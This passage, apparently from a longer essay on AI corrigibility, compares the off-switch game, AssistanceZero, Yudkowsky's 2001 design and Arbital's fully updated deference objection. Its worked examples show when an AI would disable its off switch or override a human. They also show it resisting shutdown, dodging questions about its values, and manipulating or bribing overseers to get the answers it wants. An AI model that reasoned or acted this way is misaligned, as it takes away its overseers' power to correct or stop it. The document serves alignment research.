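Russell thinks AI researchers made a mistake by basing their idea of machine intelligence on human intelligence. We call people intelligent when their actions can be expected to achieve their own objectives, which is reasonable because people are entitled to have them. He argues that machines have no such entitlement, so we should judge them by whether their actions achieve our objectives. He finds it puzzling that researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine could not be certain about the state of the world or the effects of its actions, but mostly kept assuming that it could be certain of its objective. A program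 that recommends medical treatments, for example, does not start out knowing what the patient, the relatives, the doctors and the insurers each prefer.

### A switch the robot could disable

The off-switch game reduces all this to one decision. The robot is considering an action a, which would be worth U to the human. She knows U, at least well enough to act on it, but can't write down her utility function for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first. It can carry out a at once, bypassing the human by disabling the switch or in some other way. It can switch itself off, a move written s. Or it can make the move w(a), which means that it tells the human what it intends to do and waits, and she then either switches it off or lets it proceed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of being switched off at 0, so the payoffs, which are the same for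 both players, are as follows:

| Robot's move | Human would press the switch | Human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| w(a): wait | 0 | U |
| a: act at once | U | U |
| s: switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of its other two moves:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action proceed when it is worth U to her. If Δ is positive, the robot leaves the switch working and lets her decide. If Δ is negative, the robot acts without her when it expects the action to do good, and switches itself off when it expects harm.

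Suppose first that the human is perfectly rational, so she lets the action proceed if U is at least 0 and presses the switch if it is below 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ can't be negative in this case. If U is positive, she lets the robot proceed, so waiting yields U, the same as acting at once and more than switching off. If U is negative, she stops the robot, so waiting yields 0, the same as switching off and more than acting. Waiting never does worse than either alternative, so it can't do worse on average. If the robot gives some probability to positive values of U and some to negative ones, waiting does strictly better on average than both.

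For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −20 otherwise, and the robot puts p at 0.8. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits, the human lets it proceed in the good cases and stops it in the bad ones, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Its incentive to wait is therefore 4, which is the loss it expects the human to prevent. Greater confidence makes the incentive smaller but doesn't remove it. At p = 0.999, acting has an expected value of 9.97 and waiting 9.99.

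This is a better result than utility indifference, which gives an agent no reason to keep its shutdown button working. The robot in the example would give up nearly 4 units to keep its switch. It also has no reason to arrange for the switch to be pressed, since a press it arranged would give it no information about U.

The proof also doesn't depend on how clever the robot is. A cleverer robot might find more ways to disable the switch, but in this game it would have no motive to use them, because waiting best serves its own objective. The most attractive feature of the Berkeley proposal is that designers don't have to outwit the machine or give it a desire to obey that conflicts with its other aims. Russell cites a related result that robots tend to leave a feature of the world as it is when they don't know how much people value it.

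The robot gains from waiting only if the human's decision to press the switch is connected to U. Lightning might also shut the robot down, but it is equally likely to do so whether the action is good or bad. If the human pressed at random, letting the action proceed with a fixed probability q, waiting would be worth qE[U]. That is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0, so the robot would gain nothing by waiting and would usually lose. It would be right to protect itself against lightning, and it would treat a human who pressed at random in the same way.

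### A certain robot and a fallible human

The result changes if the robot is certain of U. If it knows that the action is worth some positive amount u, acting at once brings u and waiting brings π(u)u, so Δ = −u(1 − π(u)). This is negative if there is any chance that the human will press the switch by mistake. If u is negative, the robot's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, which brings 0, so Δ = uπ(u). This is negative if there is any chance that she will wrongly let it proceed. (The preprint by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues swaps these two formulas.) A robot that is certain of U therefore waits only if the human never errs. Even then Δ is exactly 0, so the robot is indifferent to waiting and would disable the switch for any gain, however small.

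Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that even a robot that knew U exactly could need an off switch, because the human may know facts about the world that the robot doesn't. A robot that understood her preferences perfectly but lacked one important fact could still choose something she knew to be disastrous.

People make mistakes, and a machine should sometimes take that into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. The car's uncertainty about its goal, driving safely to the school, is low, and a toddler who saw something wrong with its driving would be unlikely to understand the problem or respond sensibly. The researchers add that the argument depends on the child's limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical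 disability.

Most of the people who oversee AI systems will fall somewhere between the toddler and the perfect judge. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived a simple formula for them. The value of waiting is the expected gain from the good actions that the human rightly allows, minus the expected loss from the bad ones that she wrongly allows. Suppose she errs 5 per cent of the time in either direction. In the example with p at 0.8, waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.05 × 20 = 7.4, which is less than the 8 that a perfect human would secure but still well above the 4 from acting at once. The comparison changes as the robot becomes more confident:

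| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 | 5 | 4.25 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.975 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.395 |

At p = 0.99 the robot overrides the human, because it expects 9.7 from acting and only 9.395 from waiting. It would still wait if she were perfect. In general, waiting for the fallible human is worth 10.5p − 1 and acting is worth 30p − 20, so the robot acts without her when p is above 38/39, or about 97.4 per cent. When p is below 2/21, or about 9.5 per cent, it switches itself off without consulting her, because she might let a bad action through.

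The robot overrides her mainly because she might block something good. Above the threshold, bad actions are so rare that her mistaken presses lose more value than her correct ones save. Making her more careful about dangerous actions would therefore barely raise the threshold. If she still wrongly stopped 5 per cent of the good actions but allowed only about 0.3 per cent of the bad ones, it would rise from 97.4 to 97.6 per cent. Reducing her mistaken presses would help much more. If she erred only 1 per cent of the time in both directions, the robot would wait until it was about 99.5 per cent confident before overriding her.

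### How uncertainty and human error trade off

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's errors for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The result is

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

The slope of π, written π′, is how quickly the human becomes more willing to let the action proceed as its value to her rises. C is the event that she corrects the robot by overruling its best guess. If μ is positive, the robot's best guess is to act, and she corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, its best guess is to switch off, and she corrects it by letting the action proceed.

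The formula follows from a standard property of the normal distribution, that E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. The left-hand side is the value of waiting. If μ is positive, the best alternative is worth μ, and subtracting it leaves σ²E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]), where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she presses the switch. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, so the result is σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|E[π(U)], where E[π(U)] is the probability of a correction.

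The term |μ| Pr(C) is the expected utility the robot would lose through her corrections if they were unrelated to U, as a lightning strike would be. The other term is the value of the information in her corrections, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with her sensitivity to the difference between good and bad actions. If she isn't sensitive to that difference, π′ is 0 everywhere and the robot has no reason to wait. If on average she is more likely to allow worse actions, the robot has a reason not to wait.

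Suppose the robot expects the action to be worth 5, with a standard deviation of 3, so it puts the chance of harm at about 5 per cent. The human estimates the action's value with an error whose standard deviation is 4, and lets the robot proceed if her estimate is positive. The information term is then about 0.436 and the cost term 0.793, so Δ is about −0.36 and the robot acts without her. If she made no errors, Δ would be about 0.06 and the robot would wait. It would also wait for the fallible human if it were less sure of the action's value. If the robot's standard deviation were 8 instead of 3, the terms would be 2.44 and 1.44, and Δ would be 1.

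Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the human as noisily rational, with π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a worse judge. Such a person is equally likely to choose either option when U is zero, errs about 12 per cent of the time when U is twice β, and hardly ever errs when the stakes are much higher. The model therefore overestimates human judgement when a serious danger is also hard to see. The general formula doesn't assume noisy rationality, but it does require the robot's beliefs to be normally distributed. Wängberg and colleagues removed that restriction, and Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved similar results for a robot that learns from the human's stated preferences.

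### What deference costs the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that making a robot as uncertain as possible, so that it defers, would make it useless, because a robot with no idea what the human wants can't pick out an action worth proposing to her. They considered a company that programs a robot for a customer it has never met. The company knows roughly how its customers' preferences vary, and the robot will receive one imprecise signal of what this customer wants. In their simulations, having the robot treat the signal as less reliable than it was strengthened its incentive to defer, but the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The more actions the robot had to choose among, the more value the company had to give up for the same amount of deference.

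In the +10/−20 example, suppose the evidence justifies a confidence of 0.99, but the designer has fixed the robot's confidence at 0.8. The robot waits for the human, who errs 5 per cent of the time, and produces 9.395 on average, when acting at once would have produced 9.7. If the evidence justifies only 0.8 and the designer has fixed the confidence at 0.99, the robot acts at once and produces 4 on average, when waiting would have produced 7.4. Overconfidence loses about eleven times as much as excessive doubt here, though the comparison could go the other way with smaller possible harms and more fallible humans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, so designers should aim to represent the agent's uncertainty accurately.

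"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that its model is limited to one human, one robot and one decision, and leaves repeated decisions and errors in the robot's model of people for later work. It also acknowledges that the human at the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself whether to act. MIRI's objection develops this possibility.

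### An assistance game with real players

For some years researchers could solve only very small assistance games, typically with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell, tackled a much larger game, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The building space is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each position can hold one of ten block types, including air. Only the person can see the plan of the house, which is one of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. Each time either of them places or removes a block, their shared reward goes up by 1 if the change is correct and down by 1 if it is incorrect.

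They first tried PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns by trial and error. PPO soon learned to build almost nothing, because a novice assistant that doesn't know the plan gets most of its blocks wrong. AssistanceZero instead separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do. One neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, how well things are likely to go, and which actions look promising. The algorithm then simulates many possible continuations, weighs their outcomes by the probability the network gives each possible plan, and chooses the action that comes out best. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, where the rules and the goal are known.

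The assistant needs a model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in eighteen building sessions, half of them with a human helper, and trained a program to imitate them. Because the imitator built more slowly than real people, they combined it with planning. Models that assumed people build near-optimally predicted their actions badly, and mostly produced worse assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training a language model. One learned only to predict a builder's actions, and the other also learned to imitate an expert helper. With a simulated person building the houses, the results were:

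| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Trained to predict the builder | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also trained to imitate an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

They also had sixteen people build a house alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The sample is small, but the gap between the two AI assistants is wide. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training chatbots, because it doesn't adapt easily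 to a game with two active players. They suggest that developers could eventually train language models in assistance games, with one model playing a user whose task the assistant doesn't know and another judging whether the assistant completed it.

The participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to correction. Once, it built the walls of a house too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the rest. It treated the broken block as evidence about the plan, as an assistant should in theory, even though nobody had given it a rule about obeying corrections and the game was far too large to solve exactly.

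The experiment doesn't test deference in the sense of the off-switch game. The players can move, place blocks, break them or do nothing, so the assistant has no switch to disable and never has to choose whether to let the person overrule it. The experiment also stays close to the conditions under which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot would wait. The person can see the plan, which makes her a very good judge of what belongs where, and the test houses come from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's expectations about what people build are roughly right from the start. The experiment doesn't test what an assistant would do if the person were a worse judge or its expectations were wrong.

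To get PPO to work better, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks and no longer for the person's. This helped slightly, but they note that the result is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

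## How the two designs compare

Both designs give an AI the same reason to consult someone before it acts. The probabilities from Yudkowsky's 100,000 possible worlds can go directly into the off-switch game. Yudkowsky attached no payoffs, so the ones here are invented, with action X worth +1 if it is Friendly and −10 if it is not.

The AI starts out 90 per cent sure that X is Friendly. If it acts without asking, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by doing nothing. If it asks first and goes ahead unless the programmer objects, it acts in 89,991 Friendly worlds and 1,000 unFriendly ones, as before, so asking is worth (89,991 − 10,000) / 100,000, or about 0.80. Because the best alternative is worth 0, the incentive to wait, Δ, is also about 0.80. About 0.71 of this comes from worlds where the programmer explicitly approves, and 0.09 from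 worlds where he stays silent.

With these payoffs, the AI's best guess is that it should leave X alone. In the off-switch game's terms, the programmer therefore corrects it by letting it proceed with X. The same calculation applies whether the programmer permits X or forbids it.

The gain from asking shrinks quickly once the AI has an answer. After one programmer says "X is Friendly", the AI is 99.86 per cent confident, and acting at once is worth 0.985. If it could also ask a second programmer, who made mistakes at the same rates but independently, acting only if she didn't object would be worth 0.997, or about 0.012 more. If the two programmers shared all their misconceptions, asking the second would add nothing.

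### Advice and control

The calculation gives the same result in both designs because the AI would follow the programmer's answer anyway. In the 2001 design, though, the answer is only evidence, and the AI still decides what to do. In the off-switch game, a robot that waits leaves the decision to the human, whose press of the switch is final.

This explains why a fallible human can make waiting worse than acting, although free information never makes a Bayesian agent worse off in expectation. In the earlier example, the robot was 99 per cent sure its action was worth +10 and not −20, and the human erred 5 per cent of the time. Waiting for her was worth 9.395 and acting at once 9.7. If the robot could hear her decision and then overrule it, it would still think the action 84 per cent likely to be good after she pressed the switch. It would go ahead and get the full 9.7, so hearing her decision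 would do it no harm. Giving her control lowers its expected payoff by 0.305.

An AI that treats statements only as evidence might therefore listen to an objection and carry on. Yudkowsky needed a further argument to give programmers control, and he based it on the AI's youth. He argued that a young AI should follow human decisions even when they look wrong to it, after complaining as much as it can, because its own judgement is probably worse. It may privately note that a correction rests on a factual mistake and an evolved bias, and that it is going along only because it is young and unsure. He regarded such private disagreement as a normal part of cooperating with people, not as disobedience.

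Yudkowsky added that a more mature AI could correct the programmers' mistakes later, as long as none was irreversible. In the one-step game, a mistaken press of the off switch loses the whole value of a good action. If the robot can instead return to the action later and lose only 1 of the 10 units, waiting for the same fallible human is worth about 9.84. Acting at once is worth 9.7, so the robot waits. The argument doesn't cover irreversible mistakes. If an AI predicted one, Yudkowsky thought somebody should talk it over with the AI in case it was right, but he found it hard to imagine a catastrophic error that a young AI would notice and well-meaning humans would ignore.

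### What the AI is trying to find out

The designs differ in several other ways:

| | The 2001 design | Assistance games |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI is uncertain about | Friendliness, which exists apart from the AI and its programmers | The human's own reward |
| Main evidence | What programmers say | What the human does |
| Why correction is welcome | Programmers probably understand Friendliness better than a young AI | The human knows her reward, so her decisions carry information about it |
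| How people err | They make mistaken statements at some rate, which the AI can learn | In the usual model, they choose at random to some degree, with fewer errors when more is at stake |
| What its designers proved | No theorems | When a robot will wait in a one-step game, and how to simplify the general game |
| What else it relies on | Honest programmers, ethical injunctions and further layers of design | A suitable prior and a good model of human behaviour |

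The difference with the largest consequences is what each AI is trying to learn. In an assistance game, it is θ, which stands for what the human wants. She may choose badly or lack some fact about the world, but she can't be wrong about θ. The AI in the 2001 design is trying to learn Friendliness, which its programmers can be wrong about. It treats what they say as useful evidence, and may eventually decide that even what they sincerely wanted it to do was mistaken.

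Yudkowsky considers programmers who have a prejudice they are unaware of. His AI might discover the prejudice and discount whatever they said under its influence. In an assistance game with one of these programmers as the human, the prejudice could simply be part of θ, and the robot would serve it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the human in their game could, at the extreme, represent the whole human race, in which case one person's prejudice would count for much less. But somebody would then have to specify how to combine everyone's preferences into one reward. The 2001 design instead needs an account of what makes a claim about Friendliness correct if nobody's preferences determine it.

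The designs also differ in how an AI applies what it learns to new cases. In an assistance game, the same θ applies to every case, so when the human makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot learns something about the value of fifty of each. The basic 2001 design doesn't specify whether cases are connected in this way. Yudkowsky imagined a traffic-control AI whose programmers tell it separately, for each of several thousand vehicles, that the vehicle should travel at 40 miles per hour. If the AI assumes that its goal is as orderly as other things in the world, it will expect the same instruction for the next vehicle, but if it believes that the goal comes into existence only as the programmers speak, it has no grounds for expecting anything. He thought that almost any AI would form some expectation unless its programmers deliberately prevented it.

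### Statements, behaviour and mistakes

The contrast between statements and behaviour is not absolute, because speaking is also a kind of behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to allow for humans who explain and robots that ask. Yudkowsky treats a programmer's alarm as evidence in addition to her words, so the AI should take notice if she says "I really, really don't think you should do this!"

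A statement and an action are informative for different reasons. The statement "X is Friendly" is informative if the speaker is honest and knows about Friendliness, and if the AI understands the words. Yudkowsky expected a young AI's concepts to be sketchy, so programmers would have to label examples for it. They might tell it that some event had obscured their view of its thoughts, and it would adjust its concept of obscuring to fit. An action is informative if the person chose it with her reward in mind, and she doesn't have to put what she wants into words.

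The two designs also model human error in ways that are hard to reconcile. If the AI treats silence as consent, Yudkowsky's programmer wrongly stops only one Friendly action in 10,000 but lets through one unFriendly action in ten, mostly by saying nothing. A noisily rational human could not have these error rates under the payoffs of +1 and −10, because she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If she let through a tenth of the actions worth −10, she would also stop about 45 per cent of those worth +1. The noisily rational model describes someone who considers every proposal and sometimes misjudges it. It leaves out the overseer who fails to respond, who may be more common in practice. The more general formula for Δ can include him, provided that the robot knows how often he fails to respond.

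### Architecture and theorems

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove their off-switch theorems for only a single decision, but they state their assumptions exactly, so critics can see which one to dispute.

Yudkowsky proved nothing comparable and didn't expect proofs to help much. He cited his own "Law of Pragmatism", under which any form of thinking that somebody can formalise mathematically is "too simple to contribute materially to intelligence". He thought his goal system had a certain mathematical property, but wrote that he "can't be bothered to prove this result" and promised to name in the same section anyone who settled the question.

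He relied instead on several layers of design, each intended to catch the failures of the others. In what he called wisdom tournaments, the AI would work out how it would have behaved with false information, faulty hardware or an instinct to kill. It would then learn to stay Friendly in spite of them. He admitted that running an altered copy of the AI seemed "vastly unsafe", and he wasn't quite sure how to avoid it.

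Another layer, causal validity semantics, has the AI regard its own code as the product of its programmers' intentions. Yudkowsky compares a flaw in that code to a typing error. An AI that means to type "friendly" but sees "frqendly" deletes the q because it didn't intend it. It should treat a programmer's mistake or a bit flipped by radiation the same way, even when the error is in its goal system. The robot in an assistance game has no equivalent mechanism. It can doubt its estimate of θ, but it takes for granted its prior and its rules for interpreting the human. The 2001 design therefore aims to correct more kinds of error, but there is much less assurance that it would correct any of them.

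### When an agent can steer its own goals

In either design, an AI might try to influence what it will learn. This danger was behind Yudkowsky's warning that supergoals could become mere proxies for the signals that adjust them. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) analyses the problem for an agent that divides its probability among several utility functions.

His example, borrowed from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, is an agent that can't decide whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and gives each goal a probability of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if the corresponding goal is correct. It can also ask which goal is correct before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because they have an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while the cake has an expected value of only 0.5.

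Suppose the agent uses its present, divided values to judge everything it might do after asking. If the answer is "cake", it will bake a cake, worth 0.5 by those values. If the answer is "death", it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 it would get by causing three deaths without asking, so the agent prefers not to ask. It resists learning much as an agent with a fixed goal resists correction.

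The repair is to judge each outcome by the goal that is correct in that case. The cake then counts for 1 and the three deaths for 3, so asking is worth 2 on average and the agent asks. But suppose it can predict from earlier observations that the answer will be "cake". Asking will lead to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly divided and it can still expect 1.5 from three deaths, so it avoids the question. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and staying ignorant 1.5, so it would sacrifice up to 1.5 to be told "cake". Armstrong suggests that a cleverer agent might get the answers it wants by questioning people when they are tired, phrasing questions misleadingly, offering bribes, or taking over the channel and answering itself.

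The fault is that the agent knows which answer is coming but hasn't changed its values to match. A Bayesian agent never does this with ordinary facts. It can't expect evidence to raise its probability for a claim on average, because if it did, it should already have raised it. Armstrong requires the same of values and calls the requirement "conservation of expected ethics". If C(u) means that u is the correct utility function, then for every u and every action a,

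E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

Armstrong's condition is that no action may change the probability that the agent expects, on average, to give to any utility function. Yudkowsky's worked example meets this condition. If the AI asks about X, its confidence may rise to 99.86 or 95.24 per cent or fall to about 0.1 per cent, but the average, weighted by how likely each response is, is still 90 per cent. A system that could raise its confidence by typing "X is Friendly" itself would violate the condition. The condition thus makes precise Yudkowsky's distinction between a real probability and a number that is only called a probability.

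It isn't quite enough, as Armstrong found when he combined values with facts. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, but will learn which is which only just before it acts. It expects 1.5, since it will choose whichever is easier. If it asks about its values, a reliable source will say that the harder option is the moral one, and it will end up with only 1. It therefore avoids asking, although its average probability for each goal would have stayed at one half. To close this gap, Armstrong requires that the equation also hold conditional on any fact h:

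E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

An agent that meets this condition and judges its future acts by its future values gains nothing by manipulating what it learns. It still looks for information that would improve its decisions, but has no separate desire to learn what its values are. Armstrong thought designers might want to add that desire, at least early on, although it would again give the agent some reason to avoid certain answers.

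Armstrong didn't know how to build such an agent, and suspected that the condition might be too strong to be useful. As a fallback, he adapted his earlier idea of utility indifference so that an agent neither gains nor loses when a signal changes its goal. This removes the motive for manipulation, but he acknowledged that the agent would sacrifice anything it would value later for a tiny gain now. Like the indifferent agents that Soares and colleagues studied, it might also let the mechanism for changing its goals break down.

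An assistance game meets Armstrong's condition because its definition of the goal fixes the value of θ before the robot acts and treats the human's behaviour only as evidence about that value. If the robot can predict that she will say "cake", and she would say so only if she wanted cake, it already knows that she wants cake. Three deaths therefore have no value to it, whether or not it asks. Bribing her wouldn't help either, because she would then give the same answer whatever θ was, and a robot that understood this would learn nothing from it. External reference semantics protects the 2001 design in the same way, as long as the AI treats Friendliness as something it can't alter.

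Yudkowsky saw that this protection could fail if the definition of Friendliness depended partly on what human beings are like, because an AI might then change people's moral beliefs now to make its goals easier to satisfy later. The assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rules this out by assuming that θ never changes, so a robot earns no extra reward by talking the human into wanting something else. Real people's preferences do change, partly because of what others say and do. If θ could change during the game, the designers would have to decide whether to score the robot by what the human wanted at the start or by what she came to want. In the second case, the robot would have a reason to make her want whatever was easiest to provide.

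## The objection: an agent that has learned enough stops deferring

A robot in an assistance game gains nothing by manipulating the human, but it may still learn enough to stop deferring to her. It defers because she knows something about its goal that it doesn't, and it is also trying to find out what she knows. If it succeeds, it no longer has that reason to defer. *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on Arbital, a former online encyclopaedia with many pages on AI alignment, makes this an objection to any design that relies on uncertainty about goals to make an AI corrigible. The page names no author, but readers usually attribute it to Yudkowsky.

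The hope behind such designs is that an AI would want to shut down for the same reason people want to shut it down, which is that people know better than the AI does what it should pursue.

### When an uncertain AI accepts shutdown

Suppose an AI considers three utility functions, U<sub>1</sub>, U<sub>2</sub> and U<sub>3</sub>, equally likely to be the right one. They differ so much that no single outcome comes close to the best achievable under all three. The AI also believes that if U<sub>2</sub> is right, humans tend to pursue a goal V<sub>2</sub> that leads to fairly good results by U<sub>2</sub>, and likewise for U<sub>1</sub> and U<sub>3</sub>.

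The AI comes to favour U<sub>1</sub> and begins to act on it, but then it sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It infers that U<sub>1</sub> is wrong, since they would otherwise have left it alone, and now gives U<sub>2</sub> and U<sub>3</sub> a probability of one half each. Arbital lists five things it could do next. The utilities here are invented, on a scale where 100 is the most the AI could achieve if it knew the right function:

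| The AI's choice | If U<sub>2</sub> is right | If U<sub>3</sub> is right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with U<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to U<sub>2</sub> | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to U<sub>3</sub> | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Pursue the best compromise | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Shut down and leave matters to the humans | 70 | 70 | 70 |

In general, the AI prefers shutting down to the best compromise if

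0.5 U<sub>2</sub>(c) + 0.5 U<sub>3</sub>(c) < 0.5 U<sub>2</sub>(v<sub>2</sub>) + 0.5 U<sub>3</sub>(v<sub>3</sub>)

Here c is the outcome of the compromise, and v<sub>2</sub> and v<sub>3</sub> are the outcomes that humans would bring about if U<sub>2</sub> or U<sub>3</sub> were right. Since 55 is less than 70, the AI shuts down. It thinks humans are much worse than it is at getting results, but it still defers because they will aim at the right function, while it would have to compromise.

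This advantage grows with the number of candidates. If the AI had a hundred equally likely functions to choose from, and no compromise did better than a guess, it could expect a utility of only 1, so it would shut down for humans who could achieve 2.

The condition can also fail. Suppose that U<sub>2</sub> counts paperclips, U<sub>3</sub> counts staples, and the AI could fill the universe with either. If it filled half with paperclips and half with staples, it would score 50 whichever function was right. Humans would be unlikely to turn more than a tiny part of the universe into paperclips or staples, so they would score close to 0, and the AI would refuse to shut down. Even before it can learn anything more, the AI defers only if it believes that humans would score higher on the right function than its own best compromise would.

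### The option of learning first

Arbital then adds a sixth option, in which the AI avoids being shut down, gathers all the evidence it can about which function is right, and optimises for the result. If the AI expects to identify the right function 95 per cent of the time, this option is worth 0.95 × 100 = 95, compared with 70 for shutting down. The humans' only advantage was knowing what to aim at. Once the AI knows this too, it can expect to do better than they would, because it is better at getting results.

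The off-switch game leaves this option out. To see what difference it makes, consider again the action that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise. Waiting for a human who errs 5 per cent of the time is worth 7.4. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch, study her until it could tell good actions from bad ones with 99 per cent accuracy, and then decide for itself. This is worth

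0.8 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.01 × 20 = 7.88

minus the cost of the study. The robot therefore disables the switch if the study costs less than 0.48. If the human never erred, waiting would be worth 8, and the robot would wait even if it could study her for free.

In this example, a decision-maker who errs at a rate e in both directions produces 8 − 12e on average, whether it is the human or the robot. Each percentage point of error therefore costs 0.12:

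| Robot's accuracy after studying | Value of deciding for itself | Gain over waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.80 | −0.60 |
| 95% | 7.40 | 0 |
| 99% | 7.88 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 8.00 | 0.60 |

Even perfect knowledge would gain the robot only 0.6 on a single choice, so it waits if the effort of studying people outweighs that gain. Designers may not be able to preserve deference by making people slightly harder to study, because the robot has to do the study only once and may use what it learns in many decisions. If it faces a thousand similar choices, it gains 480 in total, and the study is worthwhile unless the effort outweighs that. A more capable robot would probably also learn faster and with less effort.

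After the study, the robot has no use even for the human's advice. If it finds that the action is good, it is 99.7 per cent confident, above the 97.4 per cent threshold for overriding her. If it finds that the action is bad, it puts the chance that the action is good at 3.9 per cent, below the 9.5 per cent threshold for switching itself off without asking. As long as her mistakes are independent of its own, nothing she decides would change its choice. Like the weather station that was right only six times in ten, which the photographer could safely ignore, she has no useful information to add. But she can also stop the robot, and leaving her in control of the switch would lower its expected payoff by about 0.36.

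Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes how a very advanced AI might study people. If its designers tell it that the right goal depends on a certain physical object, the programmers, then by default it will take them apart to learn everything about them down to the molecules, update on what it finds, and proceed without them. The example assumes that the AI doesn't already give much weight to its programmers' survival. An AI that was nearly sure they wanted to live would count their deaths against the plan, but it could still disable its off switch and study them by gentler means.

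### Resisting before it has learned

An AI may resist shutdown well before it has learned what it needs. In the example with three utility functions, the programmers are walking towards the shutdown button, but the AI expects to learn which function is right only later. If it lets them press the button, it loses the chance to learn the right function and act on it.

The AI also has to consider that resistance might fail. Suppose a failed attempt would reduce the result from 70 to 60, perhaps because the programmers would spend years dealing with the damage. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, its expected value is 95q + 60(1 − q), which is more than 70 if q is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. A weak AI might therefore cooperate for the time being, because it expects to lose.

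Arbital gives a more general version of the argument, based on the fact behind Armstrong's condition that a Bayesian agent cannot expect its beliefs to shift in a particular direction. Suppose people can predict that an AI will want to run the universe without human interference once it has seen all the available evidence. A sufficiently advanced AI should predict this at least as well as they can, so it will resist correction now, as if it had already updated. Reasoning at a high human level should be enough to make this prediction, and somewhat weaker reasoning may be too.

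The AI still can't act as though it already had the answer, because it doesn't know whether it will settle on U<sub>2</sub> or U<sub>3</sub>, just as the photographer doesn't know what tomorrow's forecast will be. It can foresee only that it will be confident in one of them and will then do better without the humans. That gives it a reason to take steps that help in either case, such as staying switched on. It still has reasons to ask questions and to avoid anything irreversible. An uncertain AI may therefore be much more careful than an AI with a fixed goal and yet be just as unwilling to let anyone turn it off.

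An AI can be "fully updated" and still be uncertain. In the exchange published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Yudkowsky said that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the resources needed to gather it. The robot in the off-switch example still makes mistakes 1 per cent of the time after its study, and so loses an average of 0.12 per decision. If it would lose more than that by removing the mistakes, it will tolerate them and act. Yudkowsky added that the AI can foresee reaching this point and will defend itself until then.

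### Why an unlearnable goal does not help

Learning ends the AI's deference, but designers can't solve this by making the AI believe that no observation will ever reveal whether U<sub>2</sub> or U<sub>3</sub> is right. The AI was willing to shut down because it believed that humans would pursue V<sub>2</sub> if U<sub>2</sub> was right and V<sub>3</sub> if U<sub>3</sub> was right. If humans behave differently in the two cases, the AI can learn which case it is in by watching them. If it believes that they behave the same way in both, it has no reason to think they will aim at the right function after it shuts down.

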